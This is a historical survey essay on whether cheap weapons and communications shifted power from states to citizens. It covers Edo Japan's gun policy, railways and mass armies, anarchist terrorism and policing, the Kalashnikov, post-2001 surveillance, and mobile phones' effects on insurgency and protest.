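Japan is a harder test, because guns spread there faster than almost anywhere and the country then had two and a half centuries of stable military rule. By the traditional account, Portuguese travellers landed with matchlock guns in 1543, and Japanese smiths were producing copies within two years. The country was then divided among warring lords. By the time Japan invaded Korea in 1592, gunners made up about 30% of its forces. Hoya, a historian at the University of Tokyo, interprets these decades through the theory of the military revolution, in which guns lead to new tactics and then to standing armies. Three warlords in succession unified the country, and the last, Tokugawa Ieyasu, founded the shogunate that ruled from 1603 to 1868.

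Japan's second unifier, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, ordered villagers to hand over swords, bows, spears and guns in the "sword hunt" of 1588. Many English-language accounts of what followed rest on *Giving Up the Gun*, a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College. According to Kirkus Reviews (1979), Perrin claimed that the Japanese gave up guns for over 200 years after 1637. If he was right, a determined government can remove a cheap and effective weapon from a whole society.

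Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, explains that Japanese historians have largely rejected the claim. The first article of Hideyoshi's order listed guns, but the second mentioned only long and short swords, and officials did not try very hard to collect firearms. The order was mostly meant to distinguish warriors from everyone else by the swords they wore. Villagers kept guns for hunting and for driving boars and deer off their crops. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors had 200. In major parts of the Kumamoto domain, villagers' guns increased from 1,630 in 1634 to 2,173 in 1641. According to Enomoto, mass disarmament came only after 1945, on the orders of the American-led occupation.

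Perrin was partly right about manufacture. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a newsletter by lupusyonderboy (2021), quotes the researcher Alexander Astroth, who holds that the shogunate deliberately ended gun-making and innovation, and that peace alone did not make guns irrelevant. In 1607 the shogunate made Nagahama the only town authorised to make guns. Later it paid the gunsmiths there a stipend whether or not they made guns, so that they would not look for other customers. Flintlocks were known in Japan from 1643 but never spread. Even so, perhaps 150,000 to 200,000 guns remained in circulation.

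The shogunate concentrated on the lords, who could organise those guns into an army. Each lord had to spend much of his time in the capital, Edo, leave his wife and heir there as hostages in effect, and pay for the processions and mansions that his rank required, which left him little money for war. A 1610 ordinance forbade villagers to use bows, spears or guns in disputes over land or water, and threatened to destroy the whole village if they did. Some well-armed villages held back from fighting each other for fear of the government. Villagers also helped to enforce the rules. One village refused to renew a man's permission to use a gun because his neighbours thought him selfish. Galindo García (2026) concludes in *Tools and regalia* that guns became a "domesticated" part of life, as tools or as ceremonial objects depending on who owned them.

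Armed villagers did rebel on a large scale once, in the Amakusa uprising of 1637–38, when about 14,000 rose against their lords. Years of shooting vermin had made them good marksmen, which may be one reason why a government force of some 120,000 with cannon struggled to defeat them. The government still won, and most of the rebels and their families, about 37,000 people, are said to have died. One lord then confiscated 324 guns from survivors in his area. His successor returned them in 1639, so he evidently did not think villagers' guns were what had threatened the government.

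In other uprisings, villagers used guns to signal to each other rather than to shoot at their lords, and the lords mostly refrained from shooting at them. These protests were a way of bargaining, often over the annual tribute. Enomoto attributes the lords' restraint partly to the shogunate's penalties, but more to their fear of losing legitimacy among the villagers. Village guns may also have helped restrain the lords, but that is hard to test, and villagers gained no share in government from them. Orwell could have answered that the Japanese had matchlocks, and he dated the democratic age from the flintlock. A more important difference is probably that Japan fought no foreign wars for two centuries, so its rulers did not need villagers as soldiers.

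### Railways and the mass army

Some European rulers relied little on their own people for soldiers. In the seventeenth century, about half the Dutch army was foreign, and foreigners made up over four fifths of the troops under Swedish command in several battles late in the Thirty Years' War. Recruiters otherwise looked for men poor enough to accept very low pay, and officers punished deserters savagely.

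The usual explanation is that the French Revolution changed this in 1793, when the government declared a *levée en masse*, a call-up of the whole nation. Onorato and colleagues tested that explanation against a rival one based on transport. Before railways, most armies took their food from the land they crossed, and an army of millions would soon have starved. Trains could supply an army of that size, and the telegraph made it possible to command.

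The data cover thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, in 443 country-years of war. The study compares each country's wartime forces before and after three dates: 1789, the year of the French Revolution; 1859, when France first made significant military use of railways; and 1970, when effective cruise missiles were becoming available.

| Date | Average change in army size | Change in share of population under arms |
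|---|---|---|
| 1789 | no clear change | no clear change |
| 1859 | about 2 million more soldiers | up 2.1 percentage points |
| 1970 | about 1.2 million fewer | down 2.0 percentage points |

The French army grew modestly during the Revolution compared with its later growth. France had 364,000 soldiers in 1747, 732,000 in 1794, 800,000 in 1812 and over five million in the First World War. The *levée* was a one-off measure, and Napoleon went back to a system in which a rich man could pay someone to serve in his place.

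A break in 1859 could have many causes, so Onorato and colleagues also looked at how much railway each country had. Each additional thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers, and once they took track into account, the jump at 1859 was no longer statistically detectable. Governments might instead have built railways because they wanted large armies, but private companies owned 93% of track in 1860 and 74% in 1900 in a sample of countries that the economist Dan Bogart studied. Bogart also found that governments built less new track after nationalising their railways. Onorato and colleagues also compared Britain's army with its navy, which gained less from trains. Between 1813 and 1917 the number of sailors rose by a little over 150%, while the army grew by 1,231%.

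The evidence that railways enlarged armies is fairly good, though much of the effect comes from the two world wars. When Onorato and colleagues exclude both wars, the link between railway track and larger armies generally holds, though it is weaker for the share of people under arms. The link between missiles and smaller armies disappears. Few great-power wars took place after 1970 in any case, and nuclear weapons arrived during the same decades. The published version, *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), keeps both the railway and the precision-weapon explanations and finds little sign that the French Revolution was a turning point.

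### What soldiers could ask for

A government that wants millions of soldiers cannot pay them all a market wage without ruinous taxes, so it conscripts them. Conscripts can hide, desert or fight badly, so men as a group have bargaining power once the government needs almost all of them. The political scientist Margaret Levi argued that people are more willing to contribute when they believe everyone else will, which gives a government a reason to end exemptions for the rich. Onorato and colleagues found that more railway track was associated with universal conscription, but not with conscription in general, which several states had introduced long before 1789.

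Alesina, Reich and Riboni have modelled what governments offered in return, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017). In their model, as states switch from mercenaries to mass conscription, elites take less for themselves, provide public goods, and try to give the population a common national identity. Building a national identity is rather different from making a concession, because the ruler gets willing soldiers by teaching them to want what he wants.

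Onorato and colleagues trace the idea that military service earns political power to an anonymous Athenian author of the fifth century BC. In the discussion of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, one reader suggested that Athenian democracy depended on the poorer citizens who rowed the warships, while another credited the heavy infantry, who were better off. If the rowers were the reason, Orwell was wrong to base his rule on how expensive and hard to make weapons are. A warship with 170 oars was expensive and hard to build, and so was a railway, but both made rulers depend on large numbers of ordinary people. Handguns were cheap, but a king could give them to hired foreigners.

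The order of events, however, is inconsistent. Below are the years in which five countries made conscription universal, from the list compiled by Onorato and colleagues, and the years in which all or nearly all men in those countries gained the vote.

| Country | Universal conscription | Vote for nearly all men |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1868 | 1907 |
| Japan | 1873 | 1925 |
| France | 1905 (briefly 1793–94) | 1848 |
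| Italy | 1907 | 1912 |
| United Kingdom | 1916 | 1918 |

Britain and Italy fit the bargaining story well. The Italian law of 1912 gave the vote at 21 to men who had completed their military service, while illiterate men who had not served had to wait until 30. But in Japan, conscripts waited 52 years for the vote. French men could vote 57 years before the rich lost their last exemptions from the army, although France had been conscripting poorer men for most of that time. Many British women gained the vote in 1918 without being liable for conscription. Their work in munitions factories may have helped, but so did decades of campaigning.

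Soldiers' leverage does not have to lead to the vote either. Communist China introduced universal conscription in 1953 and has never held competitive national elections. Its soldiers got land reform, which had abolished landlords' privileges while the Communists were still fighting for power in the 1940s. Onorato and colleagues find that the share of people under arms is about 1.3 percentage points higher in democracies, but this could equally be because voters are more willing to serve or because soldiers win the right to vote. Research they cite also links the mass wars of the twentieth century to more progressive taxes and steep falls in the richest people's share of income. Bargaining could explain both, but the wars also destroyed a great deal of wealth and governments badly needed money.

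The case for leverage has a plausible mechanism and a few cases that fit it well, but also several exceptions. The thirteen great powers aren't independent cases, since they fought the same wars and copied each other's armies. The evidence that guns alone gave citizens power over their rulers is weaker still. In early modern Europe and in Japan, the gains went to whoever could tax, supply and command the people holding the guns.

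If citizens gained because their rulers needed soldiers, we might expect them to lose some of those gains when armies shrank. Onorato and colleagues found no clear link between acquiring cruise missiles and ending conscription, but Britain had ended conscription by 1960 and the United States ended it in 1973. Neither country took the vote away from the men it no longer called up. Both have since cut their top income tax rates substantially, as the bargaining argument would predict, though there are many other explanations. Both governments still needed their voters, who paid the taxes and staffed the police and the army. Armies that needed no soldiers would be a harder test of whether citizens keep those gains.

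## How did states respond to dynamite, the Kalashnikov and mass-casualty terrorism?

Governments gave the rifles of the mass armies to men they had recruited and could discipline. Dynamite, which Alfred Nobel patented in 1867, went on sale to mining companies and railway builders, and anyone who could buy or steal a few sticks could try to assassinate a ruler.

Audrey Kurth Cronin, a security scholar at American University, explains in *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* that she studied dynamite because she had learned little from twenty years of al-Qaeda and similar groups about where terrorists' technology was heading. Her book *Power to the People* (2020) compares weapons by who can get them and what those people are free to do with them.

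### Open and closed technologies

Cronin calls a technology closed if governments or other powerful bodies restrict access to it, as they did with radar, battleships and nuclear weapons, and open if the public can buy it, pass it on and invent new uses for it. She argues that violent groups adopt open technologies that are also cheap, simple and easy to carry, and that symbolic appeal helps too.

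Orwell's rule already covered price and simplicity, and Cronin adds the freedom to experiment. Armies wanted explosives for long-range shells but found dynamite too shattering and unstable, so revolutionaries got ahead of them in making small bombs from it. Nobel tried to control dynamite through patents and his own factories, but imitators eventually sold as many as 125 varieties. Governments hesitated to regulate it, even after a run of accidents and attacks, because mines and railways depended on it.

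In *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), Deborah Avant, who studies the politics of violence, objected that the theory in Cronin's book assumes state power is the most likely remedy and so neglects what abusive governments do with the same technology. Cronin replied that she had set out to explain how non-state groups innovate, and that the book does describe abuses by states, such as the National Guard's use of a Gatling gun against striking steelworkers in Pennsylvania in 1892. Avant's objection has some force for the dynamite years, because governments' responses harmed many people who had never handled a bomb.

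### The anarchist attacks, 1880–1914

Some anarchists believed in "propaganda by the deed", the idea that a spectacular attack would rouse the masses against the state. Jensen (2009), in *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s*, calculates that anarchists killed at least 160 people and injured about 500 outside Russia between 1880 and 1914, or about five deaths a year. But between 1894 and 1912 they killed seven monarchs, presidents and prime ministers, more than any other terrorist group has. Daggers and pistols were often more practical than dynamite.

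Newspapers presented unrelated attacks as a single worldwide conspiracy, and many governments believed them. *Founded on Fear* (Klem, 2020) also concludes that contemporaries exaggerated the threat. Randall Law, the historian who introduced the discussion of Cronin's book, says that European surveillance states had already developed around a largely imaginary danger in the early nineteenth century.

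Governments first passed laws against the criminal use of explosives. Britain did so in April 1883, when its main problem was the Fenians, Irish nationalists based in the United States, rather than anarchists. Germany, Austria and Belgium followed within about three years. From the 1890s, at least thirteen countries passed laws aimed at anarchist violence, and many of these laws punished people for what they said or which group they joined. France and Portugal restricted reports of anarchists' trials, and the United States barred anarchist immigrants in 1903. In Germany and Italy, fear of terrorism also helped Bismarck and Francesco Crispi pass laws that they then used against socialist parties, which did not support terrorism.

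States changed their policing more than their laws. London's police created the Special Branch in the 1880s to investigate the Fenians and guard public figures. After an Italian anarchist murdered Empress Elizabeth of Austria in Switzerland in September 1898, European governments met in Rome for the first international conference on terrorism. According to *International Cooperation of Political Police in Europe, 1815–1914* (Liang, 1980), the conference provided for a central office in each of the nineteen participating countries to share information about anarchists by telephone and telegraph. Many of its other recommendations came to nothing. The police officials present also met twice in secret and agreed to cooperate more closely, which Jensen considers one of the conference's most important results.

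The conference also promoted a French system for recognising suspects by about a dozen fixed features of the face, such as the shape of the ear. Its advocate promised a "universal eye" to any policeman who took sixty hours of lessons. Identifying suspects was hard because most countries did not yet require passports and few used fingerprints. When an Italian living in Paterson, New Jersey, sailed home and shot King Umberto in July 1900, Paterson's police chief, who spoke no Italian, told reporters that the town had no anarchists, although it was one of their largest centres in America.

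After Umberto's death and the assassination of President McKinley in 1901, Germany and Russia pressed for a stronger agreement. Ten states signed a secret protocol in St Petersburg in March 1904, which set rules for expelling anarchists and for direct contact between police forces. The United States refused to sign, partly because it had no national police force that could cooperate. Britain, France and Italy did not sign either, and several signatories began withdrawing from direct police contact before the First World War.

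### Whether the policing worked

Jensen found no specific case in which either international agreement stopped an attack, but he has better evidence that national police forces did. The Special Branch prevented several bombings in the 1890s. Italy, whose police had failed to find the bombers of that decade, sent officers to recruit informers among its emigrants in places as far apart as Buenos Aires and Vermont. In June 1906 Italian police found three bombs hidden beside a railway line on which the king was about to travel.

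Some police informers also carried out attacks. An Italian police officer in London paid an informer who, after losing the job, used the money to travel to Brussels and shoot at the king of Belgium. In Barcelona, the authorities paid Joan Rull to help find bombs that he was planting himself. The double agent who murdered the Russian prime minister Pyotr Stolypin at a theatre in 1911 had been given his ticket by the police.

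Jensen does not think policing was the main reason anarchist attacks became rare in Italy and France after about 1900. Trade unions and socialist parties gave discontented workers another way to change things. Giovanni Giolitti, Italy's dominant politician in those years, refused to pass special laws against anarchists and encouraged the public to see assassins as delinquents rather than martyrs. Spain created special laws and police squads, tortured prisoners and treated strikes as rebellion, and its bombings and assassinations continued. Repression may have contributed to the continued violence in Spain, but Spain was also poorer than Italy and had weaker unions, so it is hard to say how much.

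Yet the police in all these countries gained new powers or more staff. Italy and Spain both expanded their capacity to watch and punish people, but only Italy clearly became better at preventing attacks.

### How the Kalashnikov spread

Stalin thought the Kalashnikov, or AK-47, gave the Soviet army an advantage, so he kept it secret and did not let North Korea have it during the Korean War. The rifle became famous in 1956, when newspapers printed a photograph of a Hungarian rebel holding one. Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, gave it to friendly governments and also used it as payment, since there was little demand for roubles abroad. China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany soon made their own, and Yugoslavia copied the design without permission. Unlike dynamite, which spread because businesses wanted to sell it, the Kalashnikov spread mainly because states wanted allies. Some of those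 states later faced rebels armed with it.

Rebels won 34.9% of their wars against governments from 1900 to 1949 and 55% after 1950, according to figures Cronin cites from the Correlates of War project, a database of conflicts. She thinks the Kalashnikov was one important reason for the increase, but not the only one. The timing supports her caution, because the later period begins before the rifle was widely available and includes the wars in which European empires, weakened by the Second World War, gave up colonies that they might once have fought longer to keep. Many rebels in those decades also had a superpower's support.

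A better test would compare places where the rifle was cheap with places where it was expensive. *What Price the Kalashnikov?* (2007), by the Small Arms Survey, a research organisation in Geneva, tries this with 326 prices from 115 countries between 1986 and 2005, taken largely from journalists' reports and an archive about the black market. A Kalashnikov cost $156 on average in Africa and $927 in western Europe, and the lowest recorded price was $12. Prices were higher where governments regulated effectively and lower where borders were porous. They also fell when neighbouring countries spent more on their armies, apparently because some of the weapons ended up across the border. *Weaponomics*, a World Bank paper by Killicoat from the same year, also found that barriers to illicit trade affected prices, and that the collapse of the Soviet Union had less influence than people supposed.

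The Small Arms Survey found that cheaper rifles went with a higher risk of civil war, even after allowing for other known risks, and that leftover weapons kept prices low and raised the risk across a region for some time after a war. Prices had no clear link with murder rates. The link with civil war is more likely to come from a shared cause than from war making guns cheap, since people who expect a war bid prices up. A government too weak to police its borders will have cheap guns and will also struggle to defeat rebels, and statistics on government effectiveness measure such weakness only roughly.

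The number of guns alone is weak evidence of who rules. The Small Arms Survey's *Global Firearms Holdings* estimates that in 2017 civilians held 857 million firearms, militaries 133 million and police 23 million. Civilians had more than five times as many guns as soldiers and police combined, and Americans alone owned about 393 million. The Survey's estimate of the world total rose from 875 million in 2006 to 1,013 million in 2017, but some of the increase comes from better reporting, and the falls in the military and police totals come mostly from new methods of estimation. The Survey was still publishing the 2017 figures in August 2026. Its *Annual Report 2025* says that rising demand is speeding the spread of weapons, including to armed groups.

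Guns are hardest to count where the state is weakest. *Monitoring Civilian Firearms in Borderlands* (Carlson and Wairagu, 2026) describes a county in northern Kenya that estimates its firearms as a fixed 10% of census households, so the estimate can rise only when the household count does. Herders there keep rifles to protect livestock where police are scarce, and councils of elders and peace committees do much of the work of keeping order. Many of these guns are illegal, but their owners' neighbours consider them legitimate. In Weber's terms, the state has not established its claim to decide who may use force. The herders did not take that power from a strong government, and collecting their rifles would not by itself create one. Some disarmament campaigns have made matters worse because weapons taken from one group reached its rivals.

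### After 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, nineteen hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people, more than eighteen times as many as the anarchists Jensen studied had killed outside Russia in 35 years. Their weapons were box cutters and the airliners they hijacked. The attack required money, flying lessons and an organisation with a base in Afghanistan, but no new weapon.

Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks, widening the FBI's powers to obtain records and monitor communications. In November it created a federal agency to screen airline passengers. A year later it combined 22 existing agencies and offices into the Department of Homeland Security, and in 2004 it placed a new director over the country's intelligence agencies. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, began secretly collecting records of Americans' phone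 calls in bulk. Other countries also widened police powers. Britain raised the limit on holding terrorism suspects without charge from seven days in 2001 to 28 days by 2006.

It is difficult to say how much the measures taken after the September 11 attacks protected the United States. No attack on a similar scale has followed, but none had happened before 2001 either, and such rare events provide very little to measure. In 2014, after a thorough review of the bulk collection of phone records, a federal oversight board reported that it could not find a single case in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. A review of locked cockpit doors might have found more benefit, and the doors required no surveillance.

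Jensen compares American conduct after 2001 with Spain's in the 1890s. In his account, both governments lacked good intelligence and resorted to torture, at Montjuïc prison in Barcelona in 1897 and at Abu Ghraib in Iraq in 2004. The torture failed to end the terrorism and damaged both governments' reputations. He also observes that governments and police forces tend to become less brutal as their intelligence improves. A state that knows more about its citizens may therefore treat them less harshly, although its power over them has grown.

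### The ratchet argument

Robert Higgs, an economist and historian, offered a general explanation for such growth in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). In an emergency, people demand action and accept taxes and controls that they would normally resist. Afterwards the government gives up only some of its new powers, so it ends up larger than it would have been without the emergency. The next emergency starts from that higher level. Higgs called this the ratchet effect, after the toothed wheel that turns only one way.

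It is hard to tell how much governments would have grown anyway. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted by Econlib (2014), pointed out that Sweden has one of the largest governments in the developed world, though it stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s. He also noted that many Western governments were already growing before 1914. Durevall and Henrekson (2010), in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-Run Government Expenditure*, tested a version of the ratchet on Swedish and British data from the early nineteenth century to 2006, asking whether the government's share of the economy rose more in bad times than it fell in good ones. They found some evidence of this between the world wars. The evidence of a lopsided pattern was stronger in Britain after 1945, but there it came from rapid spending growth in good years. They concluded that the ratchet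 is not a general cause of government spending growth.

In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs replies that economists mistook his argument for one about spending. He cares at least as much about the scope of government, its institutions and what people come to think normal. His example is the generation of ambitious Americans who worked in the War Department and the intelligence services during the Second World War. They returned to their law firms and universities with contacts and a taste for power, and then shaped American foreign policy for decades. This is a fair criticism of Durevall and Henrekson's test, which would not register a new detention law because such laws cost very little. But this broader argument is also harder to refute, since almost any government that has lived through a crisis will have kept some habit from it. Higgs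 limits his claim to the United States since the early twentieth century.

Whether laws and institutions lasted can be checked directly, and the record is mixed. Britain's 1883 explosives law is still in force. The Special Branch outlived the Fenian bombers by more than a century before the London police merged it into a new counterterrorism command in 2006. The Department of Homeland Security still exists. In 2012, 2018 and 2024, Congress renewed a 2008 law that lets the government intercept foreigners' communications, including messages Americans send them.

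Governments have also given up some powers. After 1900 Italy stopped trying anarchists before military tribunals and detaining them without a conviction. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, two years after the contractor Edward Snowden revealed it. Britain passed a law for national identity cards in 2006, which ministers defended partly as a protection against terrorism. A new government repealed the law in 2010 and destroyed the identity register. In 2011 Britain cut the limit on detention without charge from 28 days to 14, still twice the limit in September 2001.

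Governments mostly gave up conspicuous powers that opponents could campaign against. Organisations lasted longer, perhaps because they have staff and budgets and can find new work when the old threat fades. Italy gave up arbitrary detention while its police were expanding. Mussolini's dictatorship, which restored internal exile in 1926, inherited a police force that had spent decades watching radicals.

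In the capable states among these cases, dispersed violence usually left the government with more power over its citizens, even where it did little to prevent further attacks. It is less certain how much of that growth the violence caused. Policing was becoming more professional everywhere, and the passport, perhaps the most lasting control on movement, came into general use because of the First World War, not because of anarchists. Crises also overlap, as they did when the anthrax letters followed the hijackings of September 2001. Hall (2025) introduces a set of papers in which she and Christopher Coyne extend Higgs's model to several emergencies at once.

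### States that could not respond

The ratchet works only where a government can use the powers it acquires. Before the First World War, anarchists gathered where authority was weak or divided. In Egypt each European state policed its own nationals, and in Tangier the Moroccan sultan had little control. The United States partly fit this pattern because its cities and states rarely shared information and it had no national bureau of investigation before about 1910. But it was rich and stable, and later built the missing institutions.

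The Russian state lost control despite its huge political police. According to Jensen, there was no anarchist terrorism in Russia before the revolution of 1905. Central authority then collapsed for a time, and in 1906 and 1907 anarchists and other revolutionaries murdered about 4,000 people. That was 25 times the number anarchists killed in the rest of the world over 35 years, even though anarchists elsewhere had the same explosives and pistols. Something similar happened in Barcelona after the First World War, when rival gunmen, some working for employers and the authorities, others for the anarchists, killed more than 700 people between 1919 and 1923.

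In both Russia and Spain, the state lost control before most of the killing, or at least alongside it, so the weapons do not explain why the state was failing. Collapsed states full of guns raise the same problem of cause and effect on a larger scale. The disorder did not lead to a lasting decentralised order in either country. The Bolsheviks crushed the Russian anarchists, and General Primo de Rivera repressed the Spanish ones after taking power in 1923. Jensen notes that anarchists were often unable to strike at these police states at all, though Giolitti had managed without the dictators' methods.

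## Did phones and the internet shift power from states to citizens?

Mobile phones spread further than dynamite or the Kalashnikov. By 2007 there were 3.3 billion subscriptions, equal to half the world's population. The effects of phones are also easier to study than those of rifles. Nobody recorded when the first Kalashnikov reached a village, but phone companies know when they switched on each tower, so researchers can compare the same place before and after coverage arrived.

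Phones let scattered people coordinate at a distance, which once took an army's radios or a party's network of offices. In much of Africa, companies built mobile phone towers in places that had never had landlines. Until then, governments there probably had a clear advantage over rebels in communication.

### The hope and the objection

The political sociologist Larry Diamond popularised the phrase "liberation technology" in 2010. Newspapers, radio and television mostly carry messages one way, and a government can own or license them. Phones and the internet let people talk to each other cheaply, so they can pass on news that state media leave out. They can also find out how many others are discontented, which matters because a protest is safer to join when many people take part. Text messages helped bring crowds onto the streets of Manila in 2001 and Kiev during the Orange Revolution of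 2004.

The sceptic Evgeny Morozov argued in *The Net Delusion* that governments can use the same networks to watch people and spread propaganda. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell doubted that online contacts create the strong personal ties people need before they will take risks together. Egypt's government cut off phones in January 2011 to stop the protests growing, but President Mubarak resigned two weeks later.

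### Rebels with phones in Africa and Iraq

Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, divided Africa into 10,674 squares about 55 kilometres across and tested whether those with mobile coverage in early 2007 were more likely to have deadly organised violence in 2008. Coverage reached 37% of the squares, and 3.3% had violence. After allowing for population, income, mountains, distance from the capital and earlier conflict, they found that an otherwise average square had about a 1% chance of violence without coverage and 1.5% with it. The increase was nearly 300% when they compared only squares within the same country.

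Conflict can also destroy towers or keep companies away. To deal with this, Pierskalla and Hollenbach used the World Bank's ratings of how well each country regulates business. These ratings predict coverage, and Pierskalla and Hollenbach thought them unlikely to affect violence in any other way. They estimated that coverage raised the chance of violence by 18 to 29 percentage points. That is hard to believe when only 3.3% of squares had any violence, and the ratings probably reflect other differences between countries.

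Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, found the opposite in Iraq. Fewer than one Iraqi in ten lived within reach of a mobile signal at the start of 2004, but by early 2009 one company had over ten million subscribers. Shapiro and Weidmann matched the locations and starting dates of about 2,400 of its towers with 168,730 insurgent attacks recorded by American and allied forces.

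Across 63 districts, a typical increase in the number of towers (about two) was associated with 10% fewer attacks the following month, though the effect faded after about two months. In the strictest version of this test, the result was only marginally significant. A more convincing test compares towers that brought a signal to places that had none with towers that added capacity where people already had one. If companies were good at guessing where violence was about to fall, attacks should have fallen around both kinds. Attacks fell by about 40% where coverage was new, but did not fall around the other towers once Shapiro and Weidmann allowed for the general course of the war.

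Attacks also fell in a ring four kilometres beyond the newly covered areas, so insurgents had not simply moved their attacks nearby. Mortar and rocket fire, which doesn't require anyone to enter the area, rose in some comparisons, so they may have changed tactics. Roadside bombs declined most clearly, even though phones gave insurgents new ways to set them off.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement may come from measurement. The African violence data rely largely on news reports, and reporters are more likely to hear of a killing where people have phones. Reports also tend to name the nearest large town, where phone companies build first. Shapiro and Weidmann thought that these biases were unlikely to explain the whole African result, but that the true effect was probably much smaller than the estimate. Pierskalla and Hollenbach had some good answers to the concern about reporting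 bias. It should matter most in remote places, yet the link between phone coverage and violence was weaker far from capitals. In Sierra Leone, news reports from a civil war fought without local phone coverage produced much the same map of violence as a later household survey.

Phones can also help or hurt a rebellion. Rebel commanders can use them to time attacks, warn each other of patrols and spread news of government atrocities to possible recruits. Good Authority's *Will cell phones help insurgents or the regimes they oppose* adds that commanders can check whether their own men are wandering off or defecting. But a villager who sees men burying a bomb can now report them from home, without anyone seeing him walk to an army post. Soldiers can also intercept and trace rebels' calls, which is partly how American forces found Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq.

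Shapiro and Weidmann built on a model in which civilians tolerate a certain amount of violence before they inform on rebels, and tolerate less when informing is safer. In Iraq, the occupation authorities budgeted nearly $10 million to advertise a telephone tip line. Shapiro and Weidmann had no access to secret records of tips or intercepts, so they looked at where attacks declined. Interception should help soldiers hunt senior insurgents across a whole district, with no special effect near a new phone tower. Tips should help most near the tower and in Sunni areas, where insurgents were best placed to punish informers. The results fit tips better, though Shapiro and Weidmann did not rule out interception.

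Insurgents disagreed about phones. Shapiro and Siegel note in *Coordination and security* that insurgents in Afghanistan and India attacked mobile networks, while those in Iraq threatened companies for not maintaining them well enough. The Taliban ordered companies to switch off towers at night so that villagers could not call in tips. If the Iraqi study is right, Iraq's insurgents either were mistaken about their interests or valued phones for reasons other than their effect on the number of attacks.

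The most plausible explanation for the different findings in Africa and Iraq is that a tip is useful only if someone acts on it. Shapiro and Weidmann expect phones to reduce violence where security forces can respond quickly, and the forces in Iraq included the American army. Many African governments had no comparable forces. In the contest formula, phones multiply both sides' effort, but a state gets the full benefit only if it can respond to the tips it receives.

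A proper test of this explanation would apply the same method to the same kind of data in strong and weak states, and nobody has done one. Afghanistan would have been a good comparison, but the Taliban decided when many of the towers operated, so Shapiro and Weidmann could not separate the effect of phones from that of the war. Bailard (2015) compared ethnic groups instead of map squares and found only mixed support for the two mechanisms she examined. Democratic Audit's *The spread of communications technology may facilitate increases in levels of anti-government violence* (2016) compares whole countries and reports that a rise in internet users from about 4% to 11% of the population was associated with 18.9% more violent events. Countries differ in so many ways that this comparison adds little to the finer-grained studies.

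### Phones and protest

Protesters need less coordination than guerrillas, and they usually want the government to change its behaviour or resign, not to beat it in battle. *Liberation Technology* (Manacorda and Tesei, 2020) studied how mobile phone coverage affected protests across Africa between 1998 and 2012. It used lightning as a source of variation in coverage, on the assumption that lightning had no other link with protest. Lightning damages phone equipment, so areas with more lightning acquired coverage more slowly. Before phones arrived, lightning had no relation to protest, which is consistent with that assumption.

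They found that phones increased protest when the economy was doing badly but made no difference in good times. When growth fell by about four percentage points, protests per head rose by 8% to 23% more in an area with full coverage than in one with none. The effect was strongest in cities, in undemocratic countries and where the state controlled the older media, as Diamond would have expected.

Manacorda and Tesei found similar results in surveys that asked people whether they had protested, so the finding does not depend only on what journalists reported. In *Liberation Technology*, their summary for general readers in Microeconomic Insights, they attribute about half of the effect to people being better informed and half to their finding it easier to act together. They think governments allowed phones to spread despite the protests because the economic gains were worth it.

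Phones seem to change opinions as well as behaviour. PoliSciData's *How Mobile Phones Lower Rural Trust in African Governments* describes Alex Yeandle's 2025 study of remote villages as their connections improved, which examined how regular calls with relatives in the cities affected trust in the government. Sergei Guriev and two co-authors found that mobile internet reduced confidence in governments around the world and made incumbents less likely to win re-election. If Hobbes was right that obedience depends on protection, lost trust should eventually weaken the state, although voters in a democracy can replace the government without replacing the state.

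Non-violent campaigns to overthrow governments have succeeded less often as phones have spread. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth calculated in 2020 that about 65% succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34% after 2010. Chenoweth suspected that digital organising was partly responsible, because it produces big marches quickly but not the strikes and durable organisations that put pressure on a ruler. Governments had also learned from earlier uprisings. The falling rate doesn't show that phones made protest less effective, since easier organising could also lead people to start more campaigns with little chance of success.

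### What governments did with the same networks

A dictator who does not know who opposes him can try to buy off everyone with roads and schools, or frighten everyone. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu argued that digital surveillance makes both less necessary because it identifies the few people who might lead a revolt. He compared Chinese counties before and after they acquired digital surveillance systems, and found that counties with the systems spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. In Xu's view, this left even the majority who were never arrested worse off, because officials had less reason to keep them content.

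Anita Gohdes, in *Repression Technology* (2020), studied killings by the Syrian government during the civil war. She used software to sort written records of deaths by whether the killers had chosen their victim or killed indiscriminately. Targeted killing was more common where people could get online, and indiscriminate killing was more common where the government restricted access. She argues that an open network gives the government names and locations, which it loses when it closes the network to disrupt the opposition. The government also decided which areas to cut off and which to shell, so the pattern doesn't prove that the internet caused the difference.

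*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and three co-authors, found that local unrest in China led the authorities to buy more facial recognition technology for the police. People protest less in bad weather, so the paper tested whether the technology worked by comparing places when the weather favoured protest. Unrest was lower where the authorities had already bought more of the technology. Chinese censorship makes any count of unrest doubtful, and a camera network might discourage people from reporting unrest as well as from protesting. The firms that won police contracts later produced more new software, including for commercial customers.

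These studies measure power over citizens and their results agree, but they cover two harsh dictatorships. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, collects examples from elsewhere. India's Central Monitoring System lets officials tap communications without going through the phone companies, so customers cannot learn of it. Since 2020, Turkey has required large social media platforms to open local offices and comply with demands to remove content. The examples show that such powers exist in many kinds of state, but not how much difference they make.

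### Shutdowns

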